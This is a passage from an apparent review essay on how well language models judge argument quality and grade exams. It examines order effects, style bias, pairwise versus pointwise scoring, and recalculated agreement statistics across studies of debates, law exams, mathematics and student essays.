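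*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) reports the best results. The researchers used 94 pairs of arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus and counted how often a rater scored the better argument higher. They had Qwen3-14B answer a question about each of 14 quality dimensions and added up its answers. The model ranked 90% of the pairs correctly when it answered with scores from 1 to 10, but 65% when it answered yes or no.

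Much of that drop came from ties, which counted as failures. Yes/no answers produced 17 ties and the finer scale only one. If a coin toss had settled the ties, the yes/no version would have been right about 74% of the time, still clearly less often than the finer scale. The finer scale helped Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters much less, raising its accuracy from 67% to 71%.

GPT-5.5 read all the pairs in one file and chose the better argument in each, without scoring the arguments separately. It was also right 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a program that scores arguments with ordinary text-processing tools and no language model. The program was right 91% of the time, which is one more pair than GPT-5.5.

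Programs like this check the surface of the text. One that GPT-5.5 wrote looks for insults and for words such as "because", "however" and "for example", but can't tell whether the reason after "because" is any good. Its success suggests that the better arguments in these pairs were usually recognizable by their style, and perhaps by their length, which predicted the crowd's choices well in the larger collection that the Dagstuhl posts come from. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorized parts of the corpus, which has been public since 2017. They don't explain how they chose the pairs, so it is hard to know how many were closely matched. A score of 90% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed an argument's reasoning. A better test would use pairs that have the same connecting words and length but differ in whether the premises support the conclusion.

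## Language models choosing between two arguments

A language model can also read two arguments and pick the better one, as GPT-5.5 did on the Dagstuhl pairs. Comparing helps people partly because it hides differences in how strictly they score. When one model scores every argument, there are no such differences between raters, so comparing should help less. It could still help somewhat, because a comparison can pick up a difference too small to change a score.

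### GPT-4 and the voters on 833 debates

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had four models judge 833 political debates from the now-closed site debate.org. In each debate, one user argued for a proposition and another against it, over at least two rounds. Other users then voted on which side had made the more convincing arguments, or called it a tie. The researchers used 4,871 votes, about six per debate, and treated the majority verdict as correct.

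GPT-4 matched the majority in 60.5% of debates, and individual voters did so 60.7% of the time. The other models did much worse. GPT-3.5 reached 42.7% and the largest version of Llama 2 only 24.9%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Combining all four models' answers gave 61.9%, hardly better than GPT-4 alone. Rescala and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 judges debates about as well as an individual voter.

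That conclusion depends on whether a voter's own vote counted towards the majority, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Rescala and colleagues write in their methods that they compared voters with the majority of all votes, which includes each voter's own, but in their results they write that they compared each vote with the other votes.

If all six voters on a debate picked one of the three verdicts at random, each would match the panel's most common verdict 54% of the time, because their own vote counts toward it. A model picking at random would match it 33% of the time.

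The meaning of the 60.7% depends on whether each voter's own vote counted towards the most common verdict. For a rough calculation, suppose that in every debate, 55% of all voters favour one verdict and the rest split evenly between the other two. Voters on a panel of six would then match the panel's most common verdict about 60% of the time, close to the reported figure, but a seventh voter would match it only about 46% of the time. On these assumptions, GPT-4 was much better than an individual voter if each voter's own vote counted, and about equal if it didn't.

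GPT-4 also had less to read than the voters did, because the researchers cut whole rounds from the end of long debates to fit the smallest model's input limit. On the other hand, GPT-4 may have seen some of the debates during training. The researchers prompted it with 100 excerpts and could not get it to reproduce the full texts, but they acknowledge that it may still have seen them.

GPT-4 could often tell which side most voters found more convincing, but it was not much use for predicting how one person would react. For 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, the researchers described each voter's background to GPT-4 and to crowd workers, and asked which side the voter would agree with after the debate. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and crowd workers 39.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But agreeing with a side is different from finding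 its arguments better, because people often keep their original view even when the other side argues well.

### Twelve open models on 13,952 pairs

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters on the crowd comparisons in Webis-ArgQuality-20. For each pair, the models chose the argument that was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, or marked a tie. The researchers ran every comparison three times, took the majority answer, and converted the results into Bradley-Terry scores.

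The table shows results averaged over the three qualities. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives ordinary Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published agreement figures and the share of each label.

| Rater | Agreement with people | Rank correlation with human scores | Reported kappa | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, three examples | 52.9% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
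| Qwen2.5 72B, no examples | 50.8% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 22B, no examples | 42.9% | −0.09 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Always the first argument | 46.9% | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Random answers | 35.8% | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The reported kappas can't be ordinary Cohen's kappas, because a rater that always chooses the first argument, or answers at random, should score zero. The paper describes Llama's kappa of 0.49 as moderate agreement, but the usual formula gives about 0.19, which is low.

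Even 0.19 may be slightly too high. People chose the first argument in 43.2% of pairs, so always choosing it should give 43.2% agreement, but the published figure is 46.9%. The published agreement figures therefore seem a little inflated, which is why the last two rows of the recalculated column are above zero.

The mistake affects how Mistral's result should be interpreted. The researchers say that Mistral agrees moderately with people but ranks the arguments badly, and they attribute this discrepancy to its habit of choosing the second argument. With the recalculated kappa, there is no discrepancy to explain, because Mistral agreed with people no more than a rater who ignored the arguments would.

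Llama's low kappa doesn't show that it is a worse judge than a person, because each pair had only one human judgment and nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. Part of Llama's disagreement comes from ties, which people chose for 16% of pairs and Llama for 2%. When the person picked a winner, Llama picked the same argument roughly 60% of the time. That would be poor on Toledo and colleagues' pairs, where two workers agreed about 71% of the time, but good on pairs where people agree little more often than chance.

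The rankings are more reliable than the individual choices because each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, which averages out some of the noise. A correlation of 0.48 with the human scores shows that Llama's choices reflected something people also respond to, though Llama probably wasn't judging separate qualities. Its linear correlations with the human scores were almost identical for logic (0.47), rhetoric (0.48) and dialectic (0.47). The basic instructions for the three differed by a single word, so Llama may have applied one general idea of strength to all of them.

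The researchers suggest that combining different models might work better than using Llama alone. Their two best models, Llama and Qwen, look like poor candidates because their scores correlated at 0.83, so combining them would probably add little. Both models correlated less with people than with each other, partly because the human scores were noisy.

Two other findings are weaker than they look. Asking models to think step by step didn't consistently help, but the models could output only the final label, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. The researchers also call the models' answers stable, reporting that labels differed in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure, from Mistral 22B with examples, counts only the pairs where three runs gave three different answers. Even a model answering at random would give three different answers only 22% of the time. All three of Mistral's runs matched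 on just 35% of pairs.

At the other extreme, Llama with examples gave the same label in all three runs for all 13,952 pairs. This is surprising because answers on close pairs should sometimes vary at a temperature of 1. The three runs may have shared a random seed, in which case their agreement would not show how stable the model is.

### GPT-5 mini and 288 readers

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used GPT-5 mini to compare pairs of arguments that another model had written in favour of banning single-use plastics. To check its choices, they showed 50 of the pairs to 288 people. Each person judged ten pairs and had to pick the more persuasive argument in each, which gave nearly 60 judgments per pair.

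GPT-5 mini chose the majority's favourite 72% of the time. Two people chose the same argument 56% of the time, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. The researchers describe the model's figure as substantially above the human one, but this compares agreement with a majority to agreement between individuals. The fairer comparison is with individual people, who sided with the majority 65% of the time. Each person's own vote counts towards that majority, which raises the 65%, but only slightly because there were so many votes.

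GPT-5 mini's lead over an individual reader therefore shrinks from 16 percentage points to seven. On 50 pairs, the model had 36 matches, compared with about 33 for an individual. With a sample this small, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so GPT-5 mini could be better than one reader, equal to one or slightly worse.

Bamberger and colleagues also use a measure from the alternative annotator test, which sets one person aside and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of cases, but this includes every case where the two chose the same argument, because ties counted in the model's favour.

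The published figures imply that the model won about 23% of these contests, lost 16% and tied 61%. The 84% figure counts ties in the model's favor. Counted the same way, a person did at least as well as the model 77% of the time, and a coin toss would do at least as well as a person about 67% of the time. The model still did better than people, but by much less than 84% suggests.

The researchers also examined how large the differences between arguments seemed. They chose pairs with small, medium and large gaps in Bradley-Terry scores, which they had already calculated from 50,000 of GPT-5 mini's comparisons.

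| Gap in GPT-5 mini's scores | Pairs | Model matched the majority | Two people agreed | Average share of people in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 17 | 12 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 to 2 | 17 | 12 | 52% | 59% |
| 2 or more | 16 | 12 | 58% | 69% |

If the scores are on the usual logarithmic scale, a gap of 2 implies under the Bradley-Terry model that GPT-5 mini will choose the higher-scoring argument at least 88% of the time. People were much more divided on these pairs, and agreed no more than on pairs that GPT-5 mini scored as close.

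The model may have detected real differences that hurried readers missed, or it may have consistently applied a preference that most readers don't share. The vote can't show which, because it records only what readers preferred. Readers' reactions are the standard for persuasiveness, though, so when choosing between two drafts, a large gap in the model's scores is not a reliable sign that most readers will prefer the higher-scoring one.

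### When the order decides the winner

A model shows an order effect when its choice depends on which argument comes first. The crowd workers who compared the Webis arguments chose the first one 43% of the time and the second one 41%, so as a group they had almost no preference for either position. Some of the models in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* were extremely biased toward one position. When given no examples, Mistral 22B chose the second argument in about 90% of pairs, which made its ranking useless because each argument's score depended mostly on how often it came second.

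Whether a model favors the first or second argument can change with the prompt. Given three examples, Mistral 7B chose the second argument in 95% of pairs when asked about logic, but the first in 85% when asked about rhetoric. When asked about dialectic, it called 63% of pairs a tie. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's order effect once and correct for it in later tests.

Llama, the best model, was also affected by the order of the arguments. On logic, it chose the first argument in 65% of pairs and the second in 31%. If the original order was random, swapping the arguments should not much change how often Llama chooses the first or the second one. The arguments that originally came first would then win 31% of the time instead of 65%, so Llama's choice would have to change in at least a third of pairs. The researchers never swapped the arguments, so the real share could be higher.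 On rhetoric, Llama's choices were more evenly divided, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 5%.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did swap the arguments. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model setups, some using three of the four models that wrote the arguments, then decided who should win. Most models appeared twice, once with more reasoning and once with less. This task differs slightly from the others because the models had to decide the case, not just say which side had argued better.

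To test the effect of order, the researchers used cases where GPT-5.1 had argued one side and GPT-4o the other. These two models had the largest gap in win rates, so the results should have been fairly hard to change. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments still changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which model was judging.

| Model | Winner changed after reversal | Chose the first party | Usual verdict without arguments | Change expected between two identical runs |
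|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 92% | Up to 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 93% | Up to 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 97% | Up to 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% | Up to 21% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% | Up to 40% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To measure this inconsistency, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its most common verdict. They conclude that reversing the order changed results far more than this inconsistency did.

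That is not clear for every model. If a model gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, two runs can disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), because either run may give the unusual verdict. The last column of the table gives this figure for each model.

Gemini's 11% is no more than one might expect from running the same prompt twice. Claude's 18% is three times the expected figure, so order probably did affect its decisions. Rerunning the same prompts without changing the order would be a better control, because models may be more or less consistent when they have arguments to read.

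A model can choose the first party about half the time and still be influenced by the order of the parties. GPT-5 nano chose the first party 51% of the time, but its decision changed in 58% of trials when the order was swapped, more often than if it had tossed a coin. This can happen if a model tends to favour the first side in some cases and the second in others, because the two tendencies cancel out in the average. Seven of the 20 setups had a statistically significant overall preference for one position, and five of those seven favoured the second.

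Order effects also help explain why GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro had similar results in the main experiment. Suttle and Lillis measured how often the better advocate won, to see how much the quality of the arguments influenced each model. The better advocate won 58% to 59% of the time with GPT-5 nano and 60% to 62% with Gemini.

The reasons seem quite different. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model one argument against its original decision and none in favour. GPT-5 nano changed its decision 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced the earlier version by then, did so 7% to 11% of the time. Gemini seems to have mostly kept to its own assessment of the case. GPT-5 nano gave way to almost any argument, so when given both sides, it had trouble identifying the stronger one.

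### What swapping can fix

Researchers usually deal with order effects by asking the model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the arguments the second time. If the model picks the same argument both times, that argument wins. If the results conflict, researchers can record a tie.

Suppose a model picks the better argument 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second, and the two answers are independent.

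| Result of the two comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The better argument wins both | 48% |
| Each argument wins once | 44% |
| The worse argument wins both | 8% |

Among the 56% of pairs with a consistent winner, the model is right 86% of the time. That is well above the 70% it gets when it judges each pair once in random order, but the model leaves the other 44% of pairs undecided. If a coin toss settled those, its accuracy on all pairs would also be 70%.

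Having the model judge each pair again with the order swapped shows which results to distrust, though it doesn't make the model a better judge of any particular pair. Treating conflicting verdicts as ties keeps some arbitrary wins out of a ranking. Swapping also prevents one kind of argument from getting an unfair advantage from its position. If a study always put human arguments first and machine-written ones second, a preference for the second position would look like a preference for machine writing.

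Recording only the winner leaves out how strongly the model prefers it. A model might give the same argument a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 65%, which suggests a weak preference for that argument. Researchers can calculate this average when they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, as they can with open models.

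Swapping the order of the two arguments doesn't remove every bias. A model biased towards confident or wordy arguments will favour the same one in either order, so both comparisons can give the same wrong answer.

### Whether comparing helps models

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparing answers makes this kind of bias worse. They had two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 choose between pairs of chatbot answers from an existing benchmark. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, and checked whether the rewritten answer won.

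The models changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, so simple order effects are an unlikely explanation. Larger models were not clearly less likely to change their preference. In direct comparisons, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters changed its preference in 38% of cases, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama in 33%.

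Some of the changes may not have been mistakes, because o3-mini, the fairly capable reasoning model that rewrote the answers, may have improved some of them while changing their tone. The answers were open-ended and had no agreed correct winner, so one can't tell how often this happened.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using instructions that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. Both answers in a pair followed all the instructions, but one had been rewritten to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The models were told to judge only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions, so the correct result was always a tie. When the models scored each answer separately, the scores were tied in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the two answers, they could answer "tie", but did so in only 2% to 7% of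 pairs.

This is good evidence that comparing two answers can lead a model to report differences that don't exist. It is much weaker evidence that scores are accurate, since a model that gave every answer a 7 would also have produced a tie every time. Scores are useful only if they also separate answers that differ in quality.

Comparing two arguments can reveal real differences in quality, but it can also suggest false ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model's estimate of an argument's quality is the real quality plus a bonus for confident style. The model rounds this estimate to a whole number when it scores an argument, but when it compares two arguments, it picks the one with the higher estimate, however small the difference.

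| Quality of A | Quality of B | Style bonus for B | Scores for A and B | Winner when compared | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 5 and 5 | A | A |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5 and 5 | B | Tie |
| 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5 and 5 | B | A |
| 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 5 and 6 | B | A |

In the first row, the comparison shows a real difference that rounding hides. In the second, it shows a difference that doesn't exist, and in the third, it gives the wrong winner. Scores avoid these last two errors only because they are too coarse to reflect the style bonus. In the fourth row, however, the bonus is just enough to raise B's score to the next whole number. Comparisons are sensitive to small differences, which makes them useful for close pairs but also easy to mislead.

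If this explanation is right, scoring arguments on a finer scale should have much the same benefits and risks as comparing them. Dhole and colleagues' test provides some evidence of the benefits, since a finer scale nearly eliminated one model's ties and made it more accurate. They did not test whether the finer scale made the model easier to distract.

Coarse scores may be only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers together makes small differences in tone stand out. That would favour the more confident answer even if the scores were very fine-grained. One could test this by having a model score original and rewritten arguments on a 100-point scale, then checking whether the preferences implied by the scores change as often as direct comparisons do.

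It is also uncertain how far these results apply to arguments. An answer's tone has nothing to do with whether it has three paragraphs, but an argument's tone can affect its quality. A confident style may be a good reason to prefer an argument when judging which would persuade more people, but it is a distraction when judging which has premises that support its conclusion. Models that compare arguments for cogency therefore need more checking than models that compare them for effectiveness.

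For human raters, Toledo and colleagues suggested scoring every argument first and comparing only those with similar scores. This also makes sense for models, because it saves money and uses comparisons where scores are least informative. But order or style can most easily decide the winner in these close pairs. Anyone using this method should run each comparison in both orders, allow ties, and check the model's choices on a sample of close pairs against those of several people. The sample should include some pairs in which the better-reasoned argument is stated less confidently.

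## Grading reasoning in law, mathematics and student essays

Unlike people judging a debate about gun control, examiners often have an answer key, or at least a rubric that lists what an answer should contain and how many points each part is worth. A rubric should make agreement easier because markers don't have to decide for themselves what to look for, but they still have to decide whether an answer contains it and how much a mistake matters.

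### People marking exams and essays

Law professors agree fairly well on essay grades even without a rubric. In a 1968 study that Nagl (2026) reviews in *SoK*, 17 US professors graded the same essays without one. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The Dagstuhl experts, who worked from written definitions, reached alphas of only 0.17 to 0.45. The measures differ, but exam essays seem easier to judge, probably because everyone answers the same question and the law limits what counts as a good answer.

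A rubric seems to help further. Nagl reports that Strecker and colleagues compared two groups of markers on a German mock exam graded from 0 to 18. Grades were spread over 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. With only two groups, part of that difference could be chance.

Markers disagree about some essays even in national exams. In Estonia, two people mark each school-leaving essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third marks it if those scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. The rubric for the new electronic exams still leaves room for taste, since markers must decide whether the title is captivating and the vocabulary is rich. Karjus and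 colleagues found that scores from GPT and Gemini models tended to fall within the range of the human scores, though that range is wider, and so easier to fall within, when the two markers disagree.

*A School Student Essay Corpus* (Stahl, Michel and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher agreement on essays by German fifth- and ninth-graders. Two raters independently scored 120 of the corpus's 1,320 essays from 1 to 4 in half-point steps.

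| Quality | Alpha between the raters | Weighted kappa reported for human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Content | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Style | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The kappas are lower than the alphas, which is hard to explain. The kappas come from a later experiment in the same paper and seem to compare each rater with the final scores. On these essays, the final score was the rounded average of the two raters' scores, so the kappas should be higher. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to rely on the kappas, which are still far above the Dagstuhl figures.

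Training probably accounts for much of the agreement. Both raters were specialists in German language education from the researchers' lab. They had tested the guidelines on 30 essays and discussed their differences, and had already annotated the structure of the arguments in the corpus. The researchers had started that task with three people and kept the two whose annotations were most reliable.

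The task was also narrower than judging debate posts. Students all wrote on the same three topics, such as who was to blame for a bicycle accident, so the raters could compare hundreds of answers to one question. The seven-point scale raises alpha if near misses counted as partial agreement, since half a point is a small disagreement. The range of ages may also have helped by making good and bad essays easier to tell apart, but a wide range of quality can't be the main explanation, because about two-thirds of the essays got an overall score of 2 or 2.5.

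### When nearly every score is high

Law students who rated legal reasoning seemed to agree almost always or hardly at all, depending on the measure of agreement. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's usual test has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

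Three senior law students read 60 of the assessments alongside the court's own reasoning. They noted which steps were present, rated how comprehensive each one was from 1 to 5 (0 if missing), and rated the whole text for conciseness. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same task.

| | Step present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement between students | 97% | 87% within one point | 91% within one point |
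| Chance-corrected agreement between students | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Alpha between models | – | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Models' correlations with the students' average | – | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

The students could agree within one point 87% of the time and still have a low alpha because nearly all their scores were high. Suppose two raters scored the steps at random, giving 45% of them a 5, 40% a 4, 10% a 3 and 5% a 2. Their average would be 4.25, close to the students' average for comprehensiveness. Their scores would be within one point of each other about 82% of the time, compared with 52% if they used all five scores equally often, but their alpha would be about zero. The students' 87% is therefore only a little better than expected by chance.

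Raina and colleagues call the low alphas an artifact of this narrow range. They are partly right, because one capable model wrote all the texts, and the same students would probably have reached a higher alpha if some had been bad. But with alpha this low, a student's score is still weak evidence of which of these assessments is better. The average scores are more useful for comparing the three prompts the researchers gave GPT-5.4, and all three students ranked those prompts in the same order.

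The researchers also conclude that the models are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, because they agree with each other more than with the students. This conclusion ignores the noise in the students' scores. If individual students agree at 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect model would correlate with it at only about 0.48. A fourth student's scores would be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.14, which is lower than the correlation for any of the three models. These figures are rough because alpha falls when raters differ in leniency, and the reported correlations don't. Still, the study doesn't show that the models were worse raters than the students.

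The models' alpha of 0.41 does not show that they were better, either. With the most basic prompt, the models judged 8% of the steps to be missing, while the students judged 4% to be missing. Missing steps score zero, which widens the range of scores and raises alpha if the models mostly agree on which steps are missing. On conciseness, where no such zeros were possible, the models agreed with each other as little as the students did. DeepSeek was lenient and Claude was strict.

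### Legal errors that a model missed

A model can miss serious errors even when it has a rubric and the correct answer. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a set case. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, and then GPT-4o marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell of the table shows the committee's points, followed by GPT-4o's.

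| Author of the judgment | Legal provisions | Facts | Logic | Other criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 10 | 25 / 23 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 5 / 9 | 17 / 26 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 0 / 9 | 4 / 23 | 8 / 85 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors, and the committee failed all three judgments. GPT-4o would have passed them all. It also barely distinguished between them, scoring GPT-4.1's judgment only three points above Bielik's, compared with the committee's gap of 29 points.

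The largest gap between GPT-4o's scores and the committee's was on legal provisions, where a correct analysis would presumably help most. GPT-4o gave Claude and Bielik 28 points each for legal provisions, although Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik had not interpreted the law and had dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o's language scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude were close to the committee's, so it seems to have rewarded texts that looked like judgments without checking their substance.

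The study covers only three texts, and the committee knew that models had written them, which may have made its marking stricter. GPT-4o is also an old model. The rubric may have been part of the problem, because under a heading such as "legal provisions used" the marker still has to find the errors.

Newer models have done better with more specific rubrics. Nagl, Cope and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four US law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. GPT-5 therefore ranked the scripts much as the professors did, but it may not have passed and failed the same students.

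Al Zubaer and colleagues (2026) tested how a grading scheme and a sample solution affect language models' grading of German law exams. With both, agreement with the human grades (weighted kappa) rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law. The scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. However, the public-law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human grades.

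### Students' mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest to grade, since a step is usually either valid or not. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. An expert scored every answer, and a second person scored 50 of them without seeing the expert's scores. Four models graded the answers using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for each problem. They also graded 224 solutions that other models had written while posing as students.

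| Marker | Same score as the expert, student answers | Two or more points off, student answers | Same score, model-written answers | Two or more points off, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 answers) | 82% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 58% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 37% | 43% |

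The two people's agreement shows that the rubric can produce consistent marks, so an unclear rubric can't explain most of the models' errors. The gap is also far too large to be explained by the human test having only 50 answers.

The researchers examined the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26 cases, it differed from human graders on how severely to penalize an error, often giving partial credit for the work after a miscalculation where they followed the rubric strictly. In 20 cases, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the other 18, it misjudged answers with an unusual layout or skipped steps.

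Convention partly determines how many marks a candidate should lose for an early mistake. Nagl explains that examiners in German law exams may not penalize a candidate again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake. A model that gave credit for such reasoning would be grading correctly in those exams but not in this mathematics exam. Rubrics therefore need to state the rule, and markers need to follow it even when another rule seems fairer.

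Mao and colleagues suspect that the models struggle because students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. All four models did better at grading model-written answers, though DeepSeek only slightly. Software transcribed the students' handwriting, and some errors may remain even though the researchers checked the results. After 72 badly marked answers were rewritten in a standard style, the marks for 89% of them were still at least two points off, but the rewriting couldn't have corrected transcription errors.

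Better instructions didn't close the gap either. The researchers tried asking Gemini to verify its work and combining votes from several agents, but its grades matched the expert's on at most 39% of the answers. Qwen and Gemini also stayed below 40% when they were shown two graded answers to the same problem.

Models seem to have a similar weakness when grading competition proofs, which are harder but often model-written. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably spot incorrect proofs but are poor at deciding how much partial credit to give. Rubrics derived from reference solutions brought their grades closer to people's. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many on a scale from 0 to 7. Even with both,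 it sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods to reach false claims.

Very high correlations for proof graders are often based on average grades. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average grades for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging largely cancels out errors on individual proofs. The researchers still recommend that people check individual grades.

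In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the grades that one run of Nvidia's Nemotron gave individual proofs correlated with human grades at 0.56, and the average of five runs correlated at 0.73. By the reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula, these figures imply that two runs of Nemotron would correlate with each other at only about 0.5. When a model is that inconsistent, it is worth averaging several runs. Averaging doesn't correct differences in severity between models, though. Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1, and the human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1's.

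### The same rubric with different models

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much it matters which model applies a rubric, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences in the graders' generosity explained 0.2%. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores.

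Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six original graders score the same answers again.

| What the graders had | Intraclass correlation between graders | Rise in average score, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 |

The official answer mattered far more than the criteria and point levels, despite the paper's title. Without it, the models could still distinguish good answers from bad ones on questions they could solve themselves, including one in mathematics, but much less so on questions that required checking against the key. The evidence is thin, since three of the 12 questions never had an official answer and only five clearly separated good answers from bad ones even with the full rubric.

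In the German exams, by contrast, the grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. But Lin measured whether models agreed with each other, and an official answer may be enough for that. To match a particular examiner, as GPT-5 had to on the German exams, a model also needs to know how many points that examiner gives for each step, which a sample solution doesn't reveal.

No person graded Lin's answers, so agreement between the models could reflect shared errors. Lin did check that blank answer sheets always scored zero and that the official answers scored close to full marks (they averaged 99%), but these checks didn't test partial credit, which caused so much trouble in *RealMath-Eval*. The answers also came from models, and Mao and colleagues' graders were more accurate on model-written work than on students' work.

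On six questions with no published rubric, most of them writing tasks, the intraclass correlation was only 0.47. The graders' scores were about as close together as on most of the other questions, but the answers all received similar marks, much as in the human rights study. In the second experiment, the scores of the six essays on each topic differed by no more than 4% of full marks, with or without the rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the models may have been unable to tell them apart.

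### Where the rubric is silent

A rubric helps most when graders are checking things like whether a required step is present or a result matches the key. It helps much less with questions it doesn't address, as a study of Thailand's bar exam shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded five answers to each of three exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement among the examiners, measured by alpha, was 0.75 on two of the exam questions combined and −0.34 on the third.

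On the third question, three candidates reached the correct result but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case. The official rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two considered it good and gave them between 6 and 8. All three examiners had noticed the missing citation, so more careful reading would not have settled the disagreement, but a rule about missing citations would have.

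None of 26 models consistently scored these answers as low as the strict examiner did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models adopt the majority's reading and miss the minority's. But some models' scores look more like a compromise. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro averaged about 5.9, roughly halfway between the majority's average of 6.9 and the three examiners' average of 5.1.

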